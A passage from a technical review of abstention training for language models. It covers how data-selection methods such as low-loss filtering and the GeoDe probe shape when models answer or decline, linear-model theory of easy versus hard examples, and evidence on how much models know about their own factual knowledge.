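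Suppose a training set has 1,000 such questions, and the model's state looks the same for all of them. A single grading labels about 600 as known and 400 as unknown. By Gui and colleagues' derivation, the model with the lowest loss gives a probability of 0.6 to answering and 0.4 to declining. The known labels then have a loss of −ln 0.6 = 0.51, and the unknown labels one of −ln 0.4 = 0.92. (This treats the choice between answering and declining as a single prediction and ignores the other tokens.)

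Low-loss selection with a cut-off at 0.69 keeps all 600 known labels and discards all 400 unknown ones. This would be a perfect result if the 1,000 items were photographs of dogs, with 600 labelled "dog" and 400 labelled "cat". When the items are questions, the selected data imply that the model should always answer in this state, although 40% of its answers will be wrong.

The same happens at every level of reliability. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a single grading gives a quarter of the questions their less likely label. The ideal model assigns each of these labels a probability below 0.5, so their losses are above 0.69, while all other labels have losses below that. Dropping the quarter with the highest loss therefore removes exactly the less likely labels. In the remaining training set, the model always answers questions with a success rate above 50% and always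 declines those below it.

Whether 50% is the right place for that boundary depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. Answering a question with success rate p is worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

p > c / (1 + c).

If a wrong answer is as bad as a right one is good, the boundary for answering is 50%. If it is three times as bad, the boundary is 75%, and the model should decline all 1,000 questions.

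A model trained on all the labels would also answer these questions if it always chose the more probable option, but it would give declining a probability of 0.4. A developer who wanted more caution could make it decline whenever that probability exceeded 0.25. After low-loss selection, the probability of declining moves towards zero, so the developer can no longer use this threshold. The discarded labels were the only ones in the data that showed the model was unreliable on these questions.

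R-Tuning-01, one of the abstention selectors described earlier, keeps only about 0.6% of the questions that the model answers correctly 60% of the time, so the model gets almost no training on them. Low-loss selection keeps most of these questions and teaches the model to answer them with too much confidence.

Grading more replies to a question gives a better estimate of how often the model answers it correctly, but not a clean label. If the model is right 60% of the time, about six of ten replies will be correct. A training set could use that rate directly, for example by including the question several times, with each target appearing as often as the rate implies. That would keep the information that low-loss selection treats as an error.

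### Which lessons carry over

Some labels in abstention data are wrong, such as the "unknown" label on the "Holland" answer and the "known" label on a lucky guess. Research on noisy labels applies directly to these cases. Repeated sampling and better grading have an advantage here because they test the label itself, while a high loss only suggests that the label may be wrong.

Co-teaching would need a change to work for abstention. Its two networks can start from unrelated weights because an image's correct label doesn't depend on the network. Whether to abstain depends on what the original model knows, so both copies would have to start from that model. They would then share its gaps in knowledge and probably many of its shortcuts, which would make each less able to correct the other. Choosing what fraction of examples to drop is also harder, because the minority labels that make up a quarter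 of the example above aren't mistakes.

The bias against rare groups carries over most clearly, since it doesn't depend on whether labels are wrong or merely uncertain. Known questions about obscure subjects and unknown questions about famous ones are likely to be scarce in a set of trivia questions. Like the rare skin lesions, they could disappear from the training data without lowering the overall score. Neither the F1 scores nor the Truthful Helpfulness Score would reveal the loss. Researchers would have to report needless refusals separately for obscure and famous subjects, much as Ma and colleagues had to check each class separately to find two with zero accuracy.

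## The mathematics of keeping easy examples

GeoDe keeps the questions farthest from a probe's boundary. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) analyses this kind of selection in a linear model simple enough to solve exactly. In that model, keeping easy examples moves the learned rule closer to the selector's. This helps if the selector is more accurate than the training labels and does harm if it is less accurate.

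### A model with three directions

Each example is a list x of N numbers, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A direction w is another list of N numbers, and it sorts examples into two classes by the sign of x·w. The model uses three directions:

| Direction | What it decides | Counterpart in GeoDe |
|---|---|---|
| w_* | the true class | whether the model can answer the question |
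| w_g | the training label | whether the target is an answer or "I don't know" |
| w_o | which examples stay | the probe |

The keep-easy rule keeps examples with |x·w_o| ≥ α, and the keep-hard rule keeps those with |x·w_o| ≤ α. With w_o scaled to length 1, |x·w_o| is the distance from x to the selector's boundary. GeoDe's distance, |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, has the same form, except that the constant b moves the boundary away from the origin. The keep-easy rule keeps the easiest quarter of the examples when α is 1.15, and the keep-hard rule keeps the hardest quarter when α is 0.32.

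The share of examples that two directions label differently is the angle between them divided by 180°. A rule 18° from the truth is wrong 10% of the time, and a rule at a right angle to the truth does no better than guessing. The learner is also a linear rule, and it minimises the squared loss, (x·w − y)²/2, where the label y is +1 or −1, plus a small penalty on the size of w.

### Good labels or a good selector

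Theorem 2 in Dohmatob and colleagues assumes an unlimited supply of examples and a selector that matches the truth, and compares rules that keep the same share of examples. It favours keeping hard examples if the training labels are also excellent, and easy ones if the labels are poor.

Wrong labels explain the difference. When w_g is slightly off, it mislabels the examples between its boundary and the true one, most of which are close to both. A selector that uses the true boundary removes most of these errors by dropping the examples near it. When the labels are good, there are few errors to remove, and easy examples locate the boundary less precisely than hard ones do.

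Dohmatob and colleagues use this to explain why language models trained on mathematics sometimes do better with less data and sometimes with more. Fine-tuning on 1,000 problems chosen from a pool of 59,000 gave 56.7% on a competition test, compared with 53.3% for the whole pool. But on the hardest competition questions, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They treat the original model as the source of the labels, and as strong on average problems but weak on hard ones. This matches the experiments only loosely, because they say a larger model such as R1 wrote the solutions. The datasets compared also differ in more than size.

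### How the amount of data changes the answer

The first theoretical work assumed clean labels. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier briefly, used it to rank the examples by difficulty, and trained a second classifier on part of the data. Keeping the hardest examples worked best when there were many examples per dimension, but keeping the easiest worked better when there were few, because easy examples show roughly where the boundary is and are less likely to make the classifier overfit.

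An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same switch. Pretraining seemed to make hard examples even more useful. Sorscher and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision model on a selected 10% of CIFAR-10, and it performed as well as or better than the same model fine-tuned on the full dataset.

Even a fairly accurate selector limits how much data can safely be removed. In the theory of Sorscher and colleagues, a selector 10° from the true direction, which is wrong on 5.6% of examples, gives no benefit once fewer than 24% of the examples remain. At 20°, where it is wrong on 11.1%, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues, more pessimistically, that ranking examples by a score generally fails when 30% or less of the data remains.

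In *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) used a linear model with squared loss and clean labels, and again found that hard examples improved learning. They then had an image generator produce pictures that a classifier was uncertain about. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, training on these pictures beat earlier results with 3.4 times fewer generated pictures.

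Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, found that favouring hard examples usually worked. In some high-dimensional cases, though, easy ones were better, and taking only the hardest could fail badly. A more accurate selector also didn't always choose better data. In one image task, selectors trained on 14,720 and 1,472 examples led to about the same test error.

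### Why 2N examples can be enough

Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, worked out the best selection when the number of examples P is much larger than the number of dimensions N. The labels and the selector are both perfect. If n examples remain after selection, the angle between the learned rule and the truth satisfies

tan²(angle) = N/(n − N) · v · m₂/m₁²,

where m₁ is the average distance of the kept examples from the boundary, m₂ the average squared distance, and v the variance of the distances.

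The variance matters because of the squared loss. If every kept example is at the same distance t from the boundary, the rule w_o/t outputs exactly +1 or −1 on each one, matching every label and leaving no error for other directions to reduce. If the distances vary, no multiple of w_o matches every label exactly, and the learner reduces some of the remaining error by fitting random features of the training set.

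The best selection is therefore a thin band on each side of the boundary. Each band's width is proportional to n, so v is proportional to n² and the whole expression to n²/(n − N), which is smallest at n = 2N. The error is then about 0.23 N/P, compared with about 0.24 √(N/P) when training on everything.

With 40 dimensions and 40,000 examples, the formulas give an error of 0.76% for all the data and 0.023% for the best choice of 80 examples. Keeping the 80 hardest gives a slightly worse 0.027%, because the distances of the closest examples vary more relative to their average. Dohmatob therefore corrects the earlier claim that keep-hard is exactly optimal.

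In this result, how hard the examples are matters less than whether they are all the same distance from the boundary. The bands lie near the boundary because a normal distribution has the most examples there, which allows the thinnest bands. The same formula gives an error of 0.038% for 80 examples in thin bands one standard deviation from the boundary, which is still 20 times lower than the error with all the data. The advantage of "hard" examples here therefore depends heavily on squared loss.

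### When examples are scarce

When there are far fewer examples than dimensions, the learned direction is close to a plain average of y·x over the kept examples. Each example adds the same amount of noise, but those farther from the true boundary add more signal. Keeping an example helps if its distance from the boundary is at least half the average for the kept examples.

For a perfect selector, Dohmatob finds that this rule keeps the easiest 54%. The gain is small, though. The table gives the approximate error with 100 dimensions per example:

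| Examples kept | Error |
|---|---|
| All | 47.5% |
| Easiest 54% | 47.1% |
| Easiest quarter | 47.4% |
| Easiest tenth | 47.9% |

An imperfect selector can measure an example's distance from its own boundary but not from the true one, so the rule uses the expected true distance. For an example on the selector's boundary, this is sin θ times the average true distance over all examples, where θ is the angle between the selector's boundary and the true one. Dropping any examples helps only if sin θ is below one half, which means the selector must be within 30° of the truth, or wrong on fewer than one example in six. In a simulation by Dohmatob with a selector 36° off, training on all the data was best, as this condition predicts.

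### How selection turns the learned rule

Suppose again that data are abundant, but the selector and the training labels point in different directions. Let z₁ be the part of x along the selector, and z₂ the part perpendicular to it in the plane containing the selector and the labelling direction. No other part of x affects the label or the selection, so with unlimited data the learned rule has the form f·z₁ + g·z₂.

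Write q = 1 for a kept example and q = 0 for a dropped one, and E for the average over all examples. The usual least-squares formula, applied to each part separately, gives

f = E[q z₁ y] / E[q z₁²] = β₁/γ,

g = E[q z₂ y] / E[q z₂²] = β₂/p.

The second denominator is p, the share of examples kept, because selection depends only on z₁ and leaves z₂ with its usual variance of 1. These values match those Dohmatob gives when the penalty on the size of w is negligible. The tangent of the angle between the learned rule and the selector is g/f.

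Keeping easy examples lowers g. Far from the selector's boundary, z₁ is large and usually determines the label by itself, so the label depends little on z₂. For a selector 45.6° from the labelling direction, the average of z₂·y is 0.80 among examples on the selector's boundary and 0.12 among those two standard deviations away.

The table illustrates this case and does not report an experiment. The last two columns give the error, first assuming that the training labels are right and then assuming that the selector is right.

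| Examples kept | f | g | Angle from selector | Error if the labels are right | Error if the selector is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.559 | 0.570 | 45.6° | 0% | 25.3% |
| Easiest half | 0.544 | 0.393 | 35.9° | 5.4% | 19.9% |
| Easiest quarter | 0.504 | 0.244 | 25.9° | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Easiest tenth | 0.446 | 0.121 | 15.2° | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Hardest quarter | 0.775 | 0.785 | 45.4° | 0.1% | 25.2% |

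With all the data, the learner recovers the labelling direction exactly. With only the easiest quarter, its direction is 25.9° from the selector's and 19.7° from the labelling direction. If the labels are right, the learned rule is wrong on 10.9% of examples, even though the training set contained no mistakes. If the selector is right instead, training on the easiest quarter reduces the error from 25.3% to 14.4%, which is the case where Theorem 2 supports keeping easy examples.

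Keeping only the easiest quarter also removes most of the disagreements between the selector and the labels. The two disagree on 25.3% of all examples but on only about 7% of the easiest quarter. They disagree on 44% of the hardest quarter, which gives the learner plenty of evidence that the selector is inaccurate.

Theorem 2's result that keeping hard examples is better applies when the selector is nearly perfect. If the selector is 5° from the truth and the labels are clean, the same formulas give an error of 2.8% for training on the easiest quarter of examples and 0.8% for the hardest quarter. With unlimited clean data, training on everything still gives no error, so selection cannot improve on it.

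Low-loss selection should cause a similar turn, since it tends to drop examples whose labels disagree with the current model. Dohmatob and colleagues also consider a selector that drops exactly the examples whose labels it disagrees with. The remaining data are symmetric between the selector's direction and the labelling direction, so the learned rule must lie halfway between them. In the 45.6° case with correct labels, its error is 12.7%, even though three quarters of the data remain.

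Weighting can prevent the turn if every example has some chance of being kept. The standard method gives each kept example a weight of 1 divided by that chance. For instance, an abstention method could keep a tenth of the borderline questions at random and count each one ten times. On average, the training set would then represent the full pool. Kolossov and colleagues found that such weighting often lowers accuracy when data are limited. GeoDe can't use it because a question below its cut-off has no chance of being kept.

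### When the selector also writes the labels

In GeoDe, the sign of the probe's output also decides which questions get "I don't know" as their target. In the linear model, w_g therefore equals w_o, and the label is the sign of z₁. Since z₂ is then unrelated to the label, β₂ and g are both zero, and the learned rule points exactly along the selector.

The share of examples kept now has no effect on the rule's direction. It does change f, which is 0.80 for all the data, 0.57 for the easiest quarter and 4.73 for the hardest. But f affects only the rule's length, not the sign of its output. If the selector is 45.6° from the truth, the error is 25.3% whichever share is kept. More data or harder examples don't help, because the labels contain no information that the selector lacks.

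An invented example shows what this could mean for abstention. Suppose that whether a model can answer depends only on how strongly it retrieves the answer, but the probe weights retrieval at 0.70 and the fame of the name at 0.71. For the obscure village whose river the model can name, retrieval is one standard deviation above average and fame is two below.

| Training | Weight on retrieval | Weight on fame | Score for the village | Result |
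|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions, true labels | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | answers |
| Easiest quarter, true labels | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.27 | answers |
| Any share, probe's labels | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.73 | declines |

A learner trained on the easiest quarter of the examples with true labels relies partly on fame but still answers this question. If the probe labels those examples instead, the learner fully copies the probe's reliance on fame.

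An experiment on real images suggests that this account is too simple. Dohmatob and colleagues used one vision model both to label ImageNet pictures and to select among them, so the labels again came from the selector, but selection still mattered. Keeping easy examples worked better when the model had been trained on 160,000 pictures, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had been trained on 1.2 million. In another test, they repeatedly retrained a model on its own labels. Performance fell when they used every example but held steady when they kept only hard examples with valid labels.

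A deep network can evidently gain from selection in a way that is impossible in the linear model. For example, it might learn a general pattern from confident labels and apply it correctly to examples the labelling model mislabelled. GeoDe's models could do something similar, since they start with far more knowledge than a linear probe can express.

### What carries over to abstention

A model trained on a probe's labels can correct the probe's mistakes only by drawing on something else, such as the reference answers or what it learned in pretraining. Researchers could test for this by checking how often the fine-tuned model repeats the probe's mistakes. If it nearly always does, GeoDe has mostly trained the model to reproduce the probe's labels.

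The theory also fits GeoDe's own results badly. Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B both represent each token with 4,096 numbers, and GeoDe keeps about 19,400 questions. If a linear classifier learned the probe's labels from normally distributed activations, the formula for abundant data predicts that it would disagree with the probe on 1.7% of questions after training on the nearest quarter, and on 7.1% after training on the farthest. The nearest quarter should therefore work better, but An and colleagues report higher combined F1 scores for the farthest.

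The comparison is imperfect because GeoDe's score measures whether the model answers and abstains correctly, not whether it agrees with the probe. Still, it shows that the linear theory can't explain GeoDe's success, which may depend more on dropping questions whose reference answers are new to the model.

Cui and Lu (2026) point out in *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* that most of the theory also assumes a selector that is perfect or trained on separate data. GeoDe's selector is trained on separate data. Cui and Lu studied what happens when the selector's training examples come out of the same labelling budget as the examples it selects. Too few training examples make a poor selector, and too many leave little budget for the examples it selects, so the error is lowest somewhere in between. They saw the same pattern with chest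 X-rays. Choosing how many questions to set aside for GeoDe's probe probably involves a similar trade-off.

The most serious difference is the use of squared loss, where language models use cross-entropy. Squared loss penalises a rule for giving +3 to an example labelled +1, even though the sign is right, and easy examples are the most likely to get such large outputs. Cross-entropy has no such penalty. With unlimited, correctly labelled data, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would recover the true direction even from the easiest quarter, removing the 10.9% error in the table, because any other direction would get some of those examples wrong.

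In practice the two losses may differ less. Dohmatob and colleagues report that logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy, stayed within 5% of their predictions in simulations with 500 to 2,000 examples in 200 dimensions. Fine-tuning also stops after a few passes through the data, long before it could reach the limit. The result for selector-written labels depends less on the choice of loss, because a linear classifier trained on those labels will learn the selector's direction under either one.

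Real activations aren't independent normal variables. Retrieval strength and fame tend to rise together, so questions about obscure names with strong retrieval are rarer than they would be if the two were independent. That leaves fewer examples to separate the two cues.

Nonlinearity could make easy examples either better or worse training data. A linear rule has to use the same weights everywhere, so easy examples determine its behaviour on borderline ones. A language model can treat the two differently. It can follow retrieval on the clear questions it was trained on and fame on the borderline ones, or the other way round, and fit the training data equally well. Dohmatob's paper and the one by Dohmatob and colleagues both leave nonlinear models to future work.

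## Whether the signal comes from the question or from the model

In the linear model, retrieval strength and the fame of a name are separate numbers with known weights, but nobody can measure them that neatly in a language model. Researchers instead train several predictors of whether the model will answer correctly, each with different information, and compare their scores. Predictors with no access to the model do surprisingly well. Adding the model's activations improves prediction a little for factual questions and apparently not at all for mathematics.

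### Predicting a model's mistakes without the model

Seo and colleagues call their test the Approximate Question-side Effect, or AQE. It has three steps:

1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers a set of questions, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. sBERT, a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, converts each question into a list of numbers, without any information from Llama.
3. A classifier learns to predict from those numbers which questions Llama got right.

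The AQE is the classifier's score on new questions. The scores here are AUROCs, which measure how well a predictor ranks right answers above wrong ones, and guessing would score 0.5. An encoder this small holds few facts, so the classifier has to rely on cues like the question's topic and format.

The AQE ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions. The table compares it with a probe on Llama's hidden state at the point where the answer would begin. The last three columns show the results after Seo and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts. For ParaRel and Explain (which asks for long descriptions), they tested on domains absent from the training data. For HotpotQA, they dropped questions that compare two things. For Mintaka, they dropped yes/no and numerical questions and separated the topics.

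| Dataset | Question only | Llama's probe | Difference | Question only, after removal | Llama's probe, after removal | Difference, after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Mintaka | 0.667 | 0.771 | 0.104 | 0.616 | 0.728 | 0.112 |
| HotpotQA | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.104 | 0.554 | 0.732 | 0.178 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

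(The differences use unrounded scores. For the original Mintaka and HotpotQA, the published differences are 0.085 and 0.122, but these seem to subtract the results for another dataset, HaluEval, by mistake.)

ParaRel shows the problem most clearly. The question alone gives a score of 0.826, so the 0.888 from Llama's own probe need not reflect good self-knowledge. When the test questions come from new domains, the question-only score falls to 0.576, close to guessing, and the probe's score falls to 0.703, so the probe must have relied heavily on the domain too. On ParaRel, R-Tuning-R got 87.1% of its attempted answers right, and part of that success may also have come from recognising kinds of question.

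### Shortcuts in the question sets

Seo and colleagues found that Llama's success rate in each of ParaRel's domains tends to be close to 0 or 1. A classifier that only identifies the domain can therefore rank most of the questions correctly.

Question format matters because some formats make the answer easier to guess. On Mintaka, Llama got 72.8% of the yes/no questions right and 40.1% of the questions with numerical answers. Dropping both kinds lowered the AQE only from 0.667 to 0.641, so format explains little of the signal there. On HotpotQA, dropping the comparison questions lowered the AQE from 0.701 to 0.554.

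Incomplete reference answers are a worse problem, because they make the labels wrong. ParaRel includes a question about what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in, and the only accepted answer is "physics". Bernoulli also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that correctly answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. Many people have worked in several fields, so a predictor can raise its score on ParaRel by learning that answers to questions about fields of work are usually marked wrong.

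After Seo and colleagues removed the shortcuts they had identified, the encoder still scored between 0.55 and 0.62. Some cues in the questions remain unexplained, such as a question's difficulty or how famous its subject is.

### Why subtracting the scores is misleading

Seo and colleagues estimate self-knowledge by subtraction, on the assumption that

AUROC(question and model) ≈ AUROC(question) + AUROC(model).

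The difference is better understood as how much the hidden state adds once the question-side information is already in use, which depends on how much room for improvement is left. It can't literally be the AUROC of the model-side information, because on ParaRel that would be 0.06, far worse than guessing.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each kind of information gives a score that follows a normal distribution among the questions Llama gets right, and another with the same spread among those it gets wrong. If the averages are d standard deviations apart, then

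AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two scores are also independent within each group, their best combination has d² = d_Q² + d_M², where Q stands for the question side and M for the model side.

| ParaRel | d_Q | Combined d | d_M | AUROC of model-side information alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domains | 1.33 | 1.72 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| New domains | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

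Measured by subtraction, the contribution of model-side information roughly doubles in new domains, from 0.062 to 0.128, but it falls when measured by the other calculation. Seo and colleagues suggest that predictors use model-side information more once the shortcuts are gone, but their figures are equally compatible with predictors using it less.

The subtraction can err in either direction, and nobody knows which error is larger. Information from the question and information from the model overlap, since models are more likely to have learned facts about famous things. Attributing the whole overlap to the question underestimates the model's self-knowledge. But a small encoder may also miss features of the question that a better one would detect, and these are then wrongly counted as self-knowledge.

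Experiments with a stronger baseline confirm that the contributions aren't additive. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined token probabilities, agreement among sampled answers, and the text of the question and answer into one predictor, then measured how much the hidden states improved it. When Llama-3.1-8B had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, the hidden states added 0.004 to the AUROC. On multiple-choice questions, they added 0.039 to a baseline that included the full response. Yet hidden states alone predicted errors better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice questions. The recall baseline was already close to perfect because the identifier the model had produced was nearly enough to tell whether it was real. A high score for a probe used alone therefore doesn't show that the hidden states contain information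 unavailable elsewhere.

### Other models predict correctness about as well

A large language model is a tougher comparison than a small encoder because it can judge how hard a question is. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a set of exam questions.

The version without the answers is the relevant one for abstention, because a model that may decline has to decide before it answers. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. This similarity is only weak evidence that Llama has no special access to its own knowledge, because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU correctly, and a predictor that always predicted success would have done as well as either model.

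When the predictors also received the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at predicting whether both models' answers were correct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, which allows it to check more of the answers. This version of the task tests something closer to grading than to self-knowledge.

They then fine-tuned a single predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. With the answers included, it predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record. For Phi-3-mini, which wasn't among the eight, it reached 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's record. The shared predictor had about eight times as much training data as each of the others, which may account for part of its lead. Without the answers, it was still about 2 points more accurate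 than the single-model predictors. So models tend to fail on the same questions, and training on other models' records helps a predictor identify them.

Studies of other tasks have also found little sign of special access. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict how their own behaviour would change with the prompt, but each did no better than the other model trained on the same data. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) reports a probe that predicted how well one model performed under different image conditions. The partial correlation was 0.44 using the model's own hidden states and 0.35 and 0.33 using those of two other models, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

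A null result means little if the model has few distinctive traits to detect. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how much of the reliable variation in models' behaviour isn't explained by the average of the other models. On their test of capability, the figure was only about 4%, because mostly the same subjects were hard for all the models. Since that figure is for whole subjects, it can't show whether one model can answer an isolated factual question that the others can't, such as the name of the river in an obscure village.

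### Where models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that agreement between models hides self-knowledge. They trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B in turn as the target. For each target, one probe was trained on the model's own hidden states and others on the hidden states of the other models. All the probes used the final token of the question, before any answer.

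On the full test sets, the target's own activations had little or no advantage. But two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. If Llama's activations contain information about whether Llama will succeed, that information also predicts whether Gemma will succeed on those questions, so a probe on Llama can predict Gemma's success well without access to Gemma.

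Ashuach and colleagues therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. There the target's own probe was better in all nine combinations of three models and three factual datasets. They express the advantage as the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that it closes,

(own AUROC − outside AUROC) / (1 − outside AUROC),

which was about 5%. On two sets of mathematics problems, the target's own activations had no advantage, even where the models disagreed.

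The consistency across nine combinations is good evidence that models have some information about their own factual knowledge, but the amount is small. In a version of the experiment that also included Qwen-3-32B, Gemma's own activations scored 0.034 higher on TriviaQA than the best outside ones, which closed 6.8% of the gap. These imply AUROCs of about 0.53 for Gemma's own probe and 0.50 for the outside one. For Llama, the corresponding AUROCs are 0.50 and 0.49. These are averages over layers, but even with the best layers, Gemma's own probe reaches only about 0.56. A model that used this signal to decide which questions to decline would do barely better than guessing in the cases where self-knowledge matters most.

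The test may also overstate the advantage. On the disagreements, Llama succeeds only where Gemma fails, so any information in Llama's activations about its own success makes the predictions about Gemma worse. This widens the gap between the two probes beyond what Gemma's information about itself contributes. The gap still shows that at least one model has information about itself.

Ashuach and colleagues argue that question difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because harder questions should lower both probes' performance equally. The results across layers also support this. The advantage is near zero in the early layers, becomes reliably positive from about the tenth to fifteenth layer, and then grows, as one would expect if it came from retrieving facts.

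Much of the rest of the signal comes from names. When each question was reduced to its names and nouns, probes on the target model kept 75% of their above-chance performance on TriviaQA, the dataset GeoDe trains on. These words still passed through the target model, so the result doesn't show that the signal comes from the question rather than the model. The signal could reflect how famous a name is or how familiar it is to this particular model.

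Comparing two answers to the same question rules out the question as the source of the signal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that hidden states added little to predictions across questions once the baseline included the question's difficulty, but could still be used to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. However, these measurements were taken after the model had started reasoning, which may be too late to decide whether to abstain.

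### Recognising a name

Changing a model's activations can show which information it uses when it refuses. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions correspond to a recognisable property of the text.

Researchers asked Gemma 2 for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They then looked for directions that were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

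Strengthening the unknown-name direction in the 2-billion-parameter chat model made it refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name direction led the model to make up an answer about an invented player it would otherwise have declined to describe. The effects were weaker in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

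The unknown-name direction also makes later parts of the model attend less to the name, and they need that attention to extract facts about it. Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, before any chat training. Chat training seems to have linked refusal to a signal that already existed, and abstention fine-tuning could do the same.

That signal is partly self-knowledge, because it depends on what the model learned. But it only shows whether the model knows the name, and the decision to abstain should depend on whether it knows the particular fact. If asked for a detail it never learned about a famous city, the model would still make up an answer, even though the known-name direction would be active.

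A model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four Polish language models on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 names in each group. Linear probes separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00, even in the smallest model. But the models, from smallest to largest, described 0, 2, 10 and 19 of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. With a more lenient judge, the counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33.

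Predicting which famous athletes a model would get right was much harder. The best probe reached 0.93 on the largest model, but the results were inconsistent with so few athletes, and in one case the probe scored below Brzezinka's threshold for chance. The models also barely used the signal. In 2,520 answers, including those about invented athletes, they refused twice and hedged once.

Both studies compare clear cases. Ferrando and colleagues dropped the names the model knew only slightly, and Brzezinka chose names that were either famous or nearly unknown. The studies show that models represent the difference between these extremes, which is the difference a model would learn from easy examples. Neither study shows how well the signal works for questions in between.

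### Wrong answers that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. The model strongly associates Obama with Chicago, and the same association would produce a correct answer to the question of where he taught law.

They separated such errors from plain guesses by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If blocking it changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error *associated*, because the model had relied on the name. They called the other errors *unassociated*. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

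The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers.

| Predictor | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The number of Wikipedia page views for the subject is enough to detect most unassociated errors, and the best probe adds only 0.06. Popularity doesn't help detect associated errors, because both these errors and correct answers mostly concern popular subjects, but the probe still reaches 0.69. So hidden states contain some weak information about correctness that popularity doesn't.

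The gap between the columns results partly from defining the two groups by dependence on the subject's name. The refusal experiments give stronger evidence. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA to answer 1,000 questions correctly and to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors. The fine-tuned model refused 82% of new questions with unassociated errors and 28% of those with associated errors. But it also refused 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, so its refusals didn't distinguish associated errors from knowledge. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate on them only to 33%.

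Keeping a question that the model firmly gets wrong, such as the one it always answers with "New York", makes sense only if the model's internal state differs from its state when it knows the answer. For associated errors, there seems to be a difference, but one too small for ordinary fine-tuning to use with 1,000 examples. Firm mistakes aren't always associated errors, so this may not apply to all of them.

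GeoDe may handle these errors badly. If its probe responds mainly to familiarity and recall, GeoDe will place a question about Obama's birthplace well on the known side, keep it, and use the correct answer as the target. The fine-tuned model would then learn the answer to that question, but not to express doubt when a similar association could mislead it elsewhere. Associated errors made up only 16% of all errors in the experiment, but about 29% of errors about the most popular subjects, which people probably ask about most.

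### Selection removes the cases that separate the cues

If correctness depends on both kinds of information, keeping easy examples has a predictable effect. Let q be a question-side cue, such as the fame of the name, and m a model-side cue, such as the strength of retrieval. Both are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, and positive values suggest that the model can answer. The selector gives them equal weight:

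s = (q + m)/√2.

It labels a question as known if s is positive and unknown if s is negative, and it keeps the questions with the largest |s|.

For a given s, q has the opposite sign with probability 1 − Φ(|s|). Over all questions, this probability is spread evenly between 0 and 50%. In the clearest quarter, it ranges from 0 to 12.5% and averages 6.25%. In the least clear quarter, it ranges from 37.5% to 50% and averages 43.75%. The same holds for m by symmetry. The two cues can't both have the opposite sign from their sum, so the last column of the table is the sum of the other two.

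| Questions | q contradicts the score | m contradicts the score | q and m conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
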